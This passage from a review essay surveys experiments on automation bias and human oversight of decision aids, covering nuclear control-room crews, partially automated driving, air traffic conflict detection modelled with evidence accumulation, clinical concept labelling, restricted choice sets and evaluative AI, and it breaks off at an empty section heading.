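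### Professional operators and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning raised a different objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), that nearly all the evidence came from students. Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, study operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. One of the four found that more automation improved routine performance, one found that it worsened it, and two found no difference. Only one of the four measured performance on the main task after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

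This is a fair warning about generalising, but "no effect" here means only that a difference was not statistically significant. The experiment with military personnel had six participants, and another of the four had three people in each condition. With groups this small, almost no effect would be detectable unless it was very large.

Jamieson and Skraaning also had their own evidence, from experiments on software that helps operators through plant procedures. Operators in a nuclear plant work through long written sequences of checks and actions. At lower settings the software supports them, and at higher settings it carries out more of the sequence itself. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, report that in an experiment at a French simulator, automating procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on failure performance,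 awareness or workload. This would be the routine benefit that the lumberjack effect predicts, without the predicted harm when automation fails. Their summary table lists the participants as licensed operators, but elsewhere in the same slides they say that most were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the software.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the better test, which used eight crews of licensed operators in a full-scale simulator in Norway. Each crew worked through four scenarios, one by hand and three with increasing amounts of automation. Each scenario began with a half-hour test of the system that relieves pressure in the plant. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut a separate block valve behind it. Then another disturbance occurred, such as a steam leak, and later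 the reactor shut down automatically. Both events brought the pressure relief system back into use, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again.

More automation did not make the crews significantly slower or worse at handling the fault, and did not change their workload. Their measured situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators themselves reported poorer cooperation with the system and more difficulties from being out of the loop when there was more automation.

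### Whether the right thing failed

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. Their main point was that a valve had failed, not the procedure software. They said that in a proper test the software would stop working, suggest a wrong step, or fail to report something critical. They thought it quite plausible that software that helps with faults would do no harm during a fault if the software itself was working.

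Jamieson and Skraaning think this definition of failure is too narrow. The stuck valve did stop the automation, because the software could not go on to the next step until the valve closed. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they use aviation accidents and incidents to argue that automation often fails in more complicated ways than by breaking down. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, a faulty altimeter reading led the automatic throttle to cut power during the approach. The throttle was following its programming, but from the pilots' point of view it had failed.

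Both sides have a point, but about different questions. An operator in a real plant will probably face more stuck valves than faulty procedure software, so it is useful to know that automating the procedures did not visibly impair how crews handled a stuck valve. But no crew had to reject a wrong instruction, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about over-reliance. The Turkish Airlines case does not change this, because there the automation acted on bad data and the pilots had to notice, whereas the software in the simulator simply stopped.

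Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored their answers against experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that knowing a valve's position matters is different from knowing the valve is open, and that an experienced operator might answer well from general knowledge. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure by arguing that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, so operators had to keep track of it, and that pausing a realistic simulation to question people disrupts their work. Those are good reasons for choosing the measure, but they don't show that it captures what operators knew when the valve stuck. General knowledge also can't easily explain why scores rose with automation, since the same crews worked at every degree of automation. Something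 improved, though it may not have been the awareness operators need to take over.

Another weakness was that the study had only eight crews, so it could have missed a real difference in performance. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions and reported that adding data from two more scenarios still showed no effect on response time or task performance (p-values of 0.78 and 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely, but surprise may still matter most. Every crew met a stuck valve in every scenario, and the early failures in the life-support experiments show how much one bad experience can change later behaviour. Random ordering spreads this problem across the conditions but does not remove it. However, crews continued to vary widely in whether and when they shut the block valve, so they had not simply learned what to do.

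The operators' ratings are harder to interpret. Wickens and colleagues accused Jamieson and Skraaning of discounting the one result that fitted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that operators might just dislike unfamiliar software, and that the lumberjack effect is a claim about performance. But expert crews may feel closer to their limits before their performance suffers, so the ratings deserve some weight as an early warning.

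Wickens and colleagues also noted that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off even if one existed. They concluded that whether the effect extends to complex workplaces is still an open question. That seems right, but it is a considerable retreat from the meta-analysis, which had described its results as confirming the effect "fairly conclusively". Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that designers can't assume the laboratory pattern will hold for trained crews, but they haven't ruled out that it does.

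Jamieson and Skraaning make a more basic criticism, which the reply leaves largely untouched. They argue that the degree of automation may be impossible to measure in a real plant, which would make a rule such as "prefer medium automation" of little use. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they describe trying to confirm how experts had classified six realistic scenarios, using records of how often and for how long each automatic device had been active. They could not reproduce the experts' classification, and by choosing a different formula they could justify almost any other. They also quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to which several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale.

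### Drivers who look away

Driving studies avoid some of this difficulty because they compare two well-defined ways of driving. In a partially automated car, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises and must be ready to take over. This is an everyday example of automated decisions that a person can override at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partially automated with manual driving. About half the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

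They expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is commonly considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Mental workload was practically the same whether drivers were supervising the automation or driving themselves, with a difference of 0.039. But drivers looked away from the road and other driving-related areas more when the automation was on, with a difference of 0.513. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that missing unpublished results had inflated this second figure.

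Some of this looking away may have been useful. Glances at the instrument panel increased the most. Vasta and Biondi counted these as unrelated to driving, but a driver might look there to check what the automation is doing. Such checks can't explain the whole increase, because glances at other places off the road also increased, by 0.395. Looking around more can also help a driver anticipate trouble. In one simulator experiment in the review, drivers using automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what other traffic was about to do.

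The evidence on side tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker. Drivers did more of them with the automation on, and the overall difference was 0.281. That result came mainly from three groups of simulator drivers, for whom the difference was 0.756. On real roads it was 0.109 and not significant. People may be more willing to use a phone in a simulator because a crash can't hurt them. There were also signs of publication bias, so the overall figure may be too high.

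People's behavior may also change with experience in ways that average results don't show. In one of the road studies, drivers did no more side tasks overall when the automation was on, but drivers already used to such systems did more. In another, experienced users spent more time looking at a side task on a tablet. Most of the studies lasted a few hours at most and had an experimenter in the car, so their results probably reflect how people supervise a new system under observation more than how they use a familiar one alone.

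## An air traffic control task: treating advice as advice or as the answer

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, modelled people's answers and response times to try to tell whether they had weighed a recommendation against other evidence or just repeated it. People judged whether two aircraft would come too close, either alone or with an aid that was right 75 or 95 percent of the time. The method came from an earlier experiment, *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021), in which the aid was right 90 percent of the time.

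### Two aircraft and eight seconds

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and some now have software that warns them which pairs may come too close. In the 2021 experiment, 24 students and other volunteers watched pairs of aircraft at the same altitude fly straight towards a crossing point. They pressed one of two keys to say whether the pair was in conflict, meaning that the two would pass within five nautical miles of each other. There were no borderline cases, since conflicting pairs would pass within 1.5 miles and the others would miss by at least 8.5. But people had only eight seconds to judge each pair from the aircraft's speeds and positions.

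Each person made 2,400 of these decisions over two days, half of them with an aid that displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beneath each aircraft. The aid was wrong on one randomly chosen trial in every ten. The researchers warned people that it was imperfect and that accepting wrong advice would cost them much more of their bonus than rejecting correct advice.

The researchers compared the aided decisions with unaided ones about matching pairs of aircraft. The times below are for correct answers only.

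| Aid's advice | Accuracy with the aid | Accuracy without it | Time with the aid | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Wrong advice led people into commission errors, but they still rejected it 73 percent of the time. They also overrode 6 percent of right advice, so by the earlier formula about 57 percent of their overrides were correct. Weighting the two rows by how often the aid was right gives an overall accuracy of about 92 percent, compared with 89 percent for people alone and 90 percent for the aid alone, so people's final say helped a little.

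People did less well by the experiment's scoring. In each block of 600 aided decisions, a correct answer earned one point, wrongly rejecting the aid lost one, and wrongly accepting it lost nine. Someone who always followed the aid would have scored zero. Based on the average figures, people scored about 373 points, but they would have scored about 415 if they had ignored the aid and matched their unaided accuracy. They didn't know the exact weights, so relying on the aid as much as they did was hardly irrational. But the advice swayed them more than was good for their bonus, even though the scoring was designed to discourage them from relying on it.

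People whose accuracy improved most when the advice was right also tended to lose the most accuracy when it was wrong (a correlation of 0.79). Participants seem to have differed mainly in how much weight they gave the aid, and less in how well they could tell when it was right.

### A race between two answers

To find out how the advice had its effect, the researchers used an *evidence accumulation model*. Models of this kind treat a quick decision as a process in which evidence for each possible answer builds up until one answer has enough. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, explain the version used here, the linear ballistic accumulator. Each answer has its own running total of evidence, which starts at some level *s* and grows at a steady rate *r*. The person gives whichever answer first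 reaches its threshold, *b*. An answer that wins the race therefore arrives after

time = *t*₀ + (*b* − *s*)/*r*

where *t*₀ is the time needed to take in the display and press the key. The starting level and the rate vary randomly from trial to trial, which is why the same person can get one pair right and a very similar pair wrong. A cautious person sets a higher threshold, which takes longer to reach but makes a lucky head start less likely to decide the race.

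Advice could change the rates in two ways. It could slow the build-up of evidence for the answer it contradicts, which the researchers call *inhibition*, or it could add directly to the answer it recommends, which they call *excitation*. If *v* is the average rate without an aid, the rates with one are:

rate for the recommended answer = *v* + *E*

rate for the other answer = *v* − *I*

This example uses invented numbers to show the mechanism and leaves out random variation. Two aircraft are in conflict, both thresholds are 2, both starting levels are 0, and *t*₀ is 0.4 seconds. A person working alone gathers evidence for "conflict" at 1.25 units a second and for "no conflict" at 0.75. The table shows what happens when the advice adds either inhibition of 0.25 or excitation of 0.75.

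| | Rate for "conflict" | Rate for "no conflict" | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1.25 | 0.75 | Conflict | 2.0 s |
| Right advice, inhibition only | 1.25 | 0.50 | Conflict | 2.0 s |
| Wrong advice, inhibition only | 1.00 | 0.75 | Conflict | 2.4 s |
| Right advice, excitation only | 2.00 | 0.75 | Conflict | 1.4 s |
| Wrong advice, excitation only | 1.25 | 1.50 | No conflict | 1.7 s |

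With inhibition, correct advice doesn't speed up the correct answer, but it holds back the wrong one, which is then less likely to be chosen by chance. Wrong advice holds back the correct answer. Excitation speeds up correct answers and, if it is strong enough, also produces quick wrong ones.

The difference matters most when the person has hardly looked at the aircraft. If both unaided rates are zero, inhibition can't produce an answer, because nothing is moving towards a threshold. Excitation of 0.75 would still produce the recommended answer in about 3.1 seconds. Strong excitation can therefore let the advice trigger a response by itself, whereas under inhibition the person still has to make a judgment, with the advice as an input.

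People can still make commission errors when they use advice only as an input. With inhibition of 0.6 in the wrong-advice case, the rate for "conflict" drops to 0.65 and "no conflict" wins after about 3.1 seconds. The person makes this mistake slowly, using their own weak evidence for the wrong answer.

### From 90 percent to 75 and 95

The response times in the 2021 experiment suggest inhibition. Right advice did not make people faster, and when they answered correctly against wrong advice, they took almost half a second longer than they did alone. In the fitted model, Strickland and colleagues found both inhibition and excitation, but their estimates of inhibition were roughly 10 to 13 standard deviations above zero, compared with only two to three for excitation. People with more excitation tended to lose more accuracy when the aid was wrong.

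The researchers tested another explanation, that people read the advice first and gave the recommended answer a head start before looking at the aircraft. In the model, a head start has the same effect as a lower threshold for that answer. When the researchers let thresholds shift with the advice, they found no support for this explanation. Thresholds also changed little between aided and unaided work, so the aid had not simply made people more careless or cautious.

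The later experiment showed that people use advice differently depending on how good it is. As before, correct advice improved accuracy, wrong advice caused errors, and people who resisted wrong advice were slower than in matching unaided decisions. The 75 percent aid affected choices and decision times less than the 95 percent aid did, and people trusted it less. Strickland and colleagues fitted the model and found that people used the 75 percent aid mainly as an adviser, and added only the 95 percent aid's advice directly to the evidence for an answer. In a 2026 summary of both experiments, they wrote that people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better.

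The people who added the advice more directly also reported more trust in the aid, whereas trust had been a poor guide to reliance among Skitka's students. Even in the 2021 experiment, trust had no significant relationship with how much the advice changed people's accuracy or speed, although a sample of 24 could easily be too small to detect one. A correlation also can't show whether trust made people rely on the aid or relying on a good aid led them to trust it.

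### Pressing the key for the computer

The 95 percent aid was formally decision support, because no answer counted until a person pressed a key. But if the advice can bring someone to the threshold for answering with little evidence of their own, the key press adds hardly anything. The system then works much like an automated decision in which a person mechanically carries out the last step. An employer who treated the key press as an independent check would in effect be counting the aid's advice twice.

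This way of using a good aid can be sensible. Suppose people kept overriding 6 percent of correct advice, as they did in 2021. With an aid that is right 95 percent of the time, they would score only 94.3 percent even if they caught every error, so they would do better to follow it every time. With an aid that is right 75 percent of the time, always following it would score 75 percent, while the 2021 override rates would give about 89 percent. Real override rates would change with the aid, but people did give the better aid more direct influence, as one would hope.

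The stronger claim that the aid took over the decision needs more evidence than excitation alone, because in the model excitation adds to the person's own evidence without replacing it. In the last row of the invented example, a clearer pair of aircraft, with a rate of 1.6 for "conflict", would still have produced the right answer, just ahead of the wrong one. Excitation would show a takeover only if it were large enough to produce an answer by itself before the person's own evidence could matter. Strickland and colleagues more modestly describe the result as "consistent with granting decision aids more autonomous influence over decisions", which seems about right.

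The model measures excitation and inhibition as changes from the unaided rates, which separates the two effects correctly only if people study the aircraft just as closely when the aid is on. If they look less carefully, both rates might fall by 0.25 while the advice adds 0.25 to the rate for the recommended answer. That rate would then be unchanged and the other would be 0.25 lower, exactly as if there had been only inhibition. Some of what looks like careful use of advice could therefore be reduced attention combined with direct reliance.

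This problem makes the finding for the 75 percent aid less reassuring than it sounds. It doesn't undermine the finding for the 95 percent aid, because less attention would make excitation look smaller. Recording where people looked would help but would not settle the matter, since some of the life-support students opened contrary readings and still erred.

The reassuring result from 2021 may also depend on the set-up. The researchers penalised people heavily for accepting wrong advice and told them immediately whenever they answered incorrectly. Many workplaces do neither, and people who never learn when the aid was wrong can't easily adjust to its reliability. The model describes choices made in a couple of seconds, and may not apply to a decision that takes an hour and involves a file of documents, where a person can go back and reconsider.

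### What later experiments add

Later evidence supports parts of this account. Strickland and colleagues applied the model to another conflict-detection experiment, led by Russell Boag, in which participants sometimes had a second task. When an aircraft had certain call signs, participants had to give a different response instead of judging the conflict. Inhibition from the advice was strong with this extra task and less certain without it. The evidence leaned slightly against any excitation in either case, but it gave fairly good support for lower excitation with the extra task than without it.

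Competing tasks usually make people monitor automation less closely. In this experiment, though, a quick answer about the conflict could have stopped people from noticing the call sign, so they had a reason not to respond as soon as the advice appeared. The experiment did not compare aids of different reliability, so it doesn't test the switch that appeared with the 95 percent aid. It suggests that how people use advice depends on how a fast answer would affect their other tasks.

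Some of this may apply to advice in general. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* used the same kind of model to study decisions to accept or reject clinical advice. Evidence accumulated at the same rate whether the advice came from an AI system or a person. The estimated probability that the rate was higher for AI advice was 51 percent, which is close to even.

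Direct influence also doesn't mean that people rely on good aids too much. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found that people use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful, and that they generally tend to underuse them. This is compatible with the air traffic result, because someone might follow a 95 percent accurate aid far more readily than a 75 percent accurate one and still override too much of its correct advice. In that case, making the person think harder about every recommendation could make their decisions worse.

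The system's formal role still matters, even if advice can sometimes work like an automated decision. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* tested this with 400 people, who had to tell signals from noise with the help of automation. They contributed less to the outcome when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it only advised them. However, leaving the decision with a person doesn't guarantee that they will judge independently.

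## A shortlist, a single suggestion or a filled-in form

The aid in the air traffic experiments always named one answer. It could instead have listed several, or filled in its answer for the person to accept or change. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tried both approaches with the same 18 clinicians.

### Labelling medical notes

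Doctors' notes are full of shorthand. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. Before researchers can search thousands of notes, someone has to mark each medical term and match it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. A clinician doing this has to notice that a term needs a label and then choose the label. Software can help only with choosing the label, or it can also find the terms that need one.

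The participants came from nine US medical institutions. Only four participants had graduated, so most of the "clinicians" were advanced medical students. Each spent about eight hours on the task, which is long for an experiment of this kind.

In the first stage, the clinician highlighted a term and the software listed ten possible labels, with a search box for finding others. Six clinicians had these lists. Seven had lists from which the researchers had removed the correct label in a quarter of the less obvious cases, and five had only the search box.

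The lists cut the median time to label a term from six seconds to three. Clinicians with the full lists also labelled more terms on average (375, compared with 337 for those with only the search box), perhaps because they tired less. Their median score against the reference answers was 80 percent, compared with 76 percent for the search-box group, but the difference could be due to chance.

The log also recorded how often clinicians searched beyond the list:

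| Where the correct label was | Searches with full lists | Searches with weakened lists |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 17% | 17% |
| On neither list | 85% | 82% |
| On the full list only | 15% | 73% |

The clinicians had evidently learned which terms the software handled badly, but they were less alert when a list lacked a label it would normally have included. On terms whose labels were normally listed, clinicians with weakened lists scored 53 percent, compared with 76 percent for the other two groups. Some chose a near match, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram, and others recorded that no suitable label existed.

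### A page that is already partly filled in

In the second stage, the software marked about three quarters of the terms in advance and entered a label for each. Clinicians could accept an entry with one click, change it or delete it. Accepting an entry therefore required an action, unlike a stock order that takes effect unless a manager changes it. All the clinicians had the lists, but a few worked without pre-filling, so the experiment tested what pre-filling added.

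The clinicians accepted over 99 percent of the correct labels. About 15 percent of the labels were wrong, and the median clinician accepted 17 percent of these. One person accepted 8 percent and another 58 percent, and neither rate matched how well that person had done in the first stage. Ten people accepted "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, as the label for a persistent cough, although the definition was one click away. Flagging some labels as low-confidence made no noticeable difference. One group also received suggestions on text that needed no label, and kept a third of them. Two of the five people in that group kept a suggested fragment that ran from the end of one sentence into the start of the next.

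Those were commission errors, but pre-filling also led to omissions. Clinicians with pre-filled pages marked a median of 58 percent of the terms that the software had left for them, compared with 74 percent for clinicians without pre-filling. The pre-filled group did 12 percent worse on average than in their own first stage on similar terms, while the other group did 4 percent better. The clinicians with pre-filling didn't notice the change. In the exit survey, all of them said that it had made the remaining terms easier to mark. One described double-checking for gaps, but had gone from marking 63 percent of such terms to 37 percent.

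Pre-filling may still have helped overall. Suppose a set of notes contains 100 terms and the software marks 76 of them. At roughly these rates, clinicians with pre-filled pages would end up with about 75 of those 76 and 14 of the other 24, or 89 in all. Clinicians without pre-filling would mark about 68 and 18, or 86 in all. Pre-filling gives a slightly higher total but includes fewer of the terms that the software missed. This matters if the labels are used to train the next version of the software, because the training data would then omit more of the terms that the current version misses.

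Correct entries saved clinicians little time. They took a median of five seconds to deal with one, compared with seven to label the same term themselves. When the entry was wrong, they were on average five seconds slower than people who labelled the term without one.

This is an early result from a small sample. The 74 percent figure comes from three people, and the group sizes reported for the second stage add up to 17, not 18. The comparison with each person's earlier work is stronger evidence, and the difference in how the two groups changed was statistically significant. But mistakes had no consequences, and people might check more carefully when a patient's treatment depends on the result. The experiment is a good reason to look for lost initiative in other settings, though it can't reliably predict how large the loss would be there.

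A much larger experiment supports the finding on accepted errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions, taken from tables in company reports. When people had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. In Levy's experiment, too, accepting an entry took less work than correcting it, so some apparent trust in a filled-in form may be reluctance to do the extra work.

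Doctors also miss many errors when they review complete drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed false statements and omissions at about the same rate.

### Choosing from a permitted set

The clinicians could always search beyond the ten labels. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter shortlist, in which people had to choose one of the options the system allowed. In their game, a wildfire spreads across a map of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile while the others may set fire to their neighbours. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left.

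An AI agent trained on the game estimates the value of putting out each burning tile. The system rescales these estimates so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It always allows the best option, and allows any other option if

score + *W* ≥ 1 − *ε*

where *ε* is a setting between 0 and 1 and *W* is a small random boost, usually less than 0.01. At *ε* = 1 the player may choose any burning tile. At *ε* = 0 the player can usually choose only the AI's favourite, so the AI is in effect playing the game.

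Suppose four tiles are burning, with these invented estimates of how many more tiles the fire will take:

| Tile to put out | Expected further losses | Score | Allowed, ignoring *W*, when *ε* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 11 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 14 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 20 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With *ε* at 0.12, the player chooses between A and B. If the expected losses were 10, 18, 19 and 20, B would score only 0.2 and the player would have to take A. The same *ε* therefore leaves people more choice when the AI gives the leading options similar scores. However, the scores are relative, so expected losses of 10.0, 10.1, 10.4 and 11.0 would produce the same scores as the table. The system would then exclude C and D even though the choice hardly mattered.

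The random boost makes *ε* easier to tune. Without it, B would suddenly become available when *ε* reached 0.1. With the amount of randomness used in the study, the system allows B about 5 percent of the time when *ε* is 0.08, 32 percent at 0.09, and always at 0.1. Average results therefore change gradually with *ε*, and games played at one setting provide information about nearby ones.

Straitouri and colleagues use this to search for the best setting. Their algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 in half, collects game results at the midpoint of each half, and compares the averages. It discards any part of the range whose average is too far below the best, halves what remains, and repeats with more games at each setting. They prove that the chosen setting gets closer to the best one as the number of games grows. But they tested the search on results from games people had already played, so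 nobody has yet tested it with live players.

For those games, the researchers recruited 1,600 people, who each played ten games at various settings. At the best setting, close to 0.1, people did about 30 percent better on average than people playing without restrictions, and 2.3 percent better than the AI playing alone. The measure is based on tiles lost, so if people alone lost 50 tiles on average, the AI alone would lose about 36 and people choosing from the permitted set about 35.

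Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI, and people added roughly one tile. The combination still beat both people alone and the AI alone, which many combinations of people and software fail to do. But the researchers seem to have measured the gain on the same games they used to find the best setting, which tends to exaggerate a small difference.

By the definitions used so far, this system combines decision support with an automated decision. The player chooses among the permitted tiles, but excluding the others is automated. This spares people from having to judge when to trust the AI, which is the purpose of the design, but it also prevents them from correcting a bad exclusion. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that such systems could help when a person knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a patient has told a doctor. But in those cases the best action is also most likely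 to be missing from the set. The game did not test this, because the AI had the same map as the players.

Researchers have also studied shortlists for single judgments. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites experiments by Babbar and colleagues in which sets of possible answers made people more accurate. It also cites research into the harm these sets can do, such as leading someone to a wrong answer when they would have been right alone.

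### Automating only the clear cases

Another way to divide the work is to let the software answer when one option is clearly ahead and leave the rest to a person. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, calculated how well this *selective automation* might do, using an experiment on visual puzzles. They divided 100 university students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles, which involved picking the missing panel of a pattern from eight choices. One group worked alone and the other four saw an AI's answer, which was right on six of the ten puzzles.

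Students working alone got 24.6 percent right. Groups shown the AI's answer averaged between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap of the image or a probability for each choice made no significant difference. The group that saw probabilities did best, at 60.5 percent, about the same as the AI's own 60 percent.

Cohen and colleagues then applied a rule to that group's answers. The rule used the AI's answer if its top two probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and the student's answer otherwise. In a simplified case with four choices, the rule would use the AI's answer if the probabilities were 46, 22, 18 and 14 percent, and the student's if they were 34, 30, 20 and 16 percent.

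| | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| The same students' answers under the rule | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |

The rule improved accuracy mainly by stopping students from overriding correct answers, and it prevented only a few of their corrections. The researchers set the 10-point threshold before looking at the students' performance, so they did not choose it to make the result look better.

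But no student worked under this rule. The second row of the table is an edited version of the first, so Cohen and colleagues treat it as a descriptive benchmark and leave it out of their statistical comparisons between groups. There were only ten puzzles, so if the rule gave a different answer on one or two, the result could change noticeably. The students had also seen the AI's answer and probabilities on every puzzle. In a live system they might see only the puzzles that the software passed to them, and might try harder, give up sooner or take the handover as a clue.

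Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For some clinicians, the software hid predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it deferred to them. On these difficult judgments, clinicians were right 62 percent of the time before the AI was introduced, 50 percent when they saw its wrong predictions, and 55 percent when it withheld them. They failed to give a needed treatment 42 percent of the time when the software withheld its prediction, compared with 31 percent without AI. Every clinician in that group had first confirmed that a missing prediction did not mean the patient was free of the condition. A calculation that assumed clinicians would perform as they did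 without AI would have overestimated their accuracy when predictions were withheld.

The rule also works only if the AI's probabilities fall when it is likely to be wrong. In a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered verbal reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the same rule would have automated many of its mistakes. Written explanations helped much more than they had with the puzzles. Students who read the AI's explanations got 72.5 percent right, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answers. They were the only group to beat the AI's 60 percent. Perhaps people can check a verbal argument more easily than a description of a visual pattern, but the two experiments also used different AI models and explanations.

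### Evidence in place of an answer

Even a shortlist starts from the software's assessment of the problem. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes starting from the person's assessment instead. Miller imagines two friends called Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it. Most decision aids resemble Bluster. Miller calls the kind that resembles Prudence *evaluative AI*. In one example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma can then see that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape count against it. The tool never picks a diagnosis, and the doctor can examine the other conditions in the same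 way.

Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that an explanation makes this worse by justifying that option. Experts tend instead to form a hunch and then test it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind did little better. Those who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it did best. A tool that supplies such evidence would support this way of working without giving people a recommendation to over-rely on, though they could still over-rely on the evidence. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach probably takes more effort. It is meant for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, made by someone who has time to explore the options.

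The best support comes from *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), which asked 302 people to judge whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The model was wrong on half of the 12 houses. People who saw a prediction agreed with the model on 74 percent of the houses it got wrong, compared with 53 percent for those who saw only evidence. The evidence group also gave somewhat more accurate probabilities and took no longer. But they disagreed with the model more often when it was right, 24 percent of the time compared with 18 percent.

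Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model is. If these rates stayed the same, and everyone who rejected a wrong price then found the right one, evidence would produce more correct answers than a recommendation only if the model was right less than about 76 percent of the time. Evidence can also mislead. For one expensive house, it pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone followed it.

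Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against each answer. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Scores measured the squared error of these estimates, so lower was better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. People who saw only a recommendation averaged 0.173, people without help 0.200, and people with the evidence tool 0.230. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the evidence made estimates worse. But people with the evidence tool took about ten seconds longer per estimate than those with a recommendation, and only 63 percent opened the evidence every time, whereas Le and colleagues had displayed it automatically. Letting people decide what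 to look at is central to Miller's proposal, but it also lets them skip the evidence.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller argue that accuracy is the wrong test. Their 290 participants decided whether a set of words contained a given theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to answer yes. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same standard as people without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller's term "hidden bias" may be too strong for the lower standard, because people without AI were very reluctant to answer yes (about 1.16 on a scale where 0 is neutral) and recommendations moved them 0.19 to 0.34 towards neutral. That shift would be useful if missed cases were a greater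 concern than false accusations, and harmful if they were a lesser one.

Most of these participants were members of the public making unfamiliar judgments, which is far from the setting Miller has in mind. De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025), in *Can Less Be More?*, came closer by having 11 doctors and 10 medical students diagnose children's forearm fractures and choose treatments. Each person used one system that recommended an answer and another that let them test their own ideas. Doctors and students did not differ significantly in how they responded to the change of system. There was a hint that testing their own ideas made students worse at handling the system's errors while doctors coped better, which would make sense if weighing evidence takes knowledge that students don't yet have. But each person saw very few cases in which the system was wrong, and 21 people are too few to settle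 the question.

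## Who has the final say: a prediction experiment and a trial with bail judges

In most of the experiments so far, everyone with an aid kept the final say, so the results can't directly show the value of having it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) took the final say away from some participants. In a Wisconsin court, other researchers instead left every decision with a judge and varied whether the judge saw a computer's recommendation.

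### Twenty maths scores

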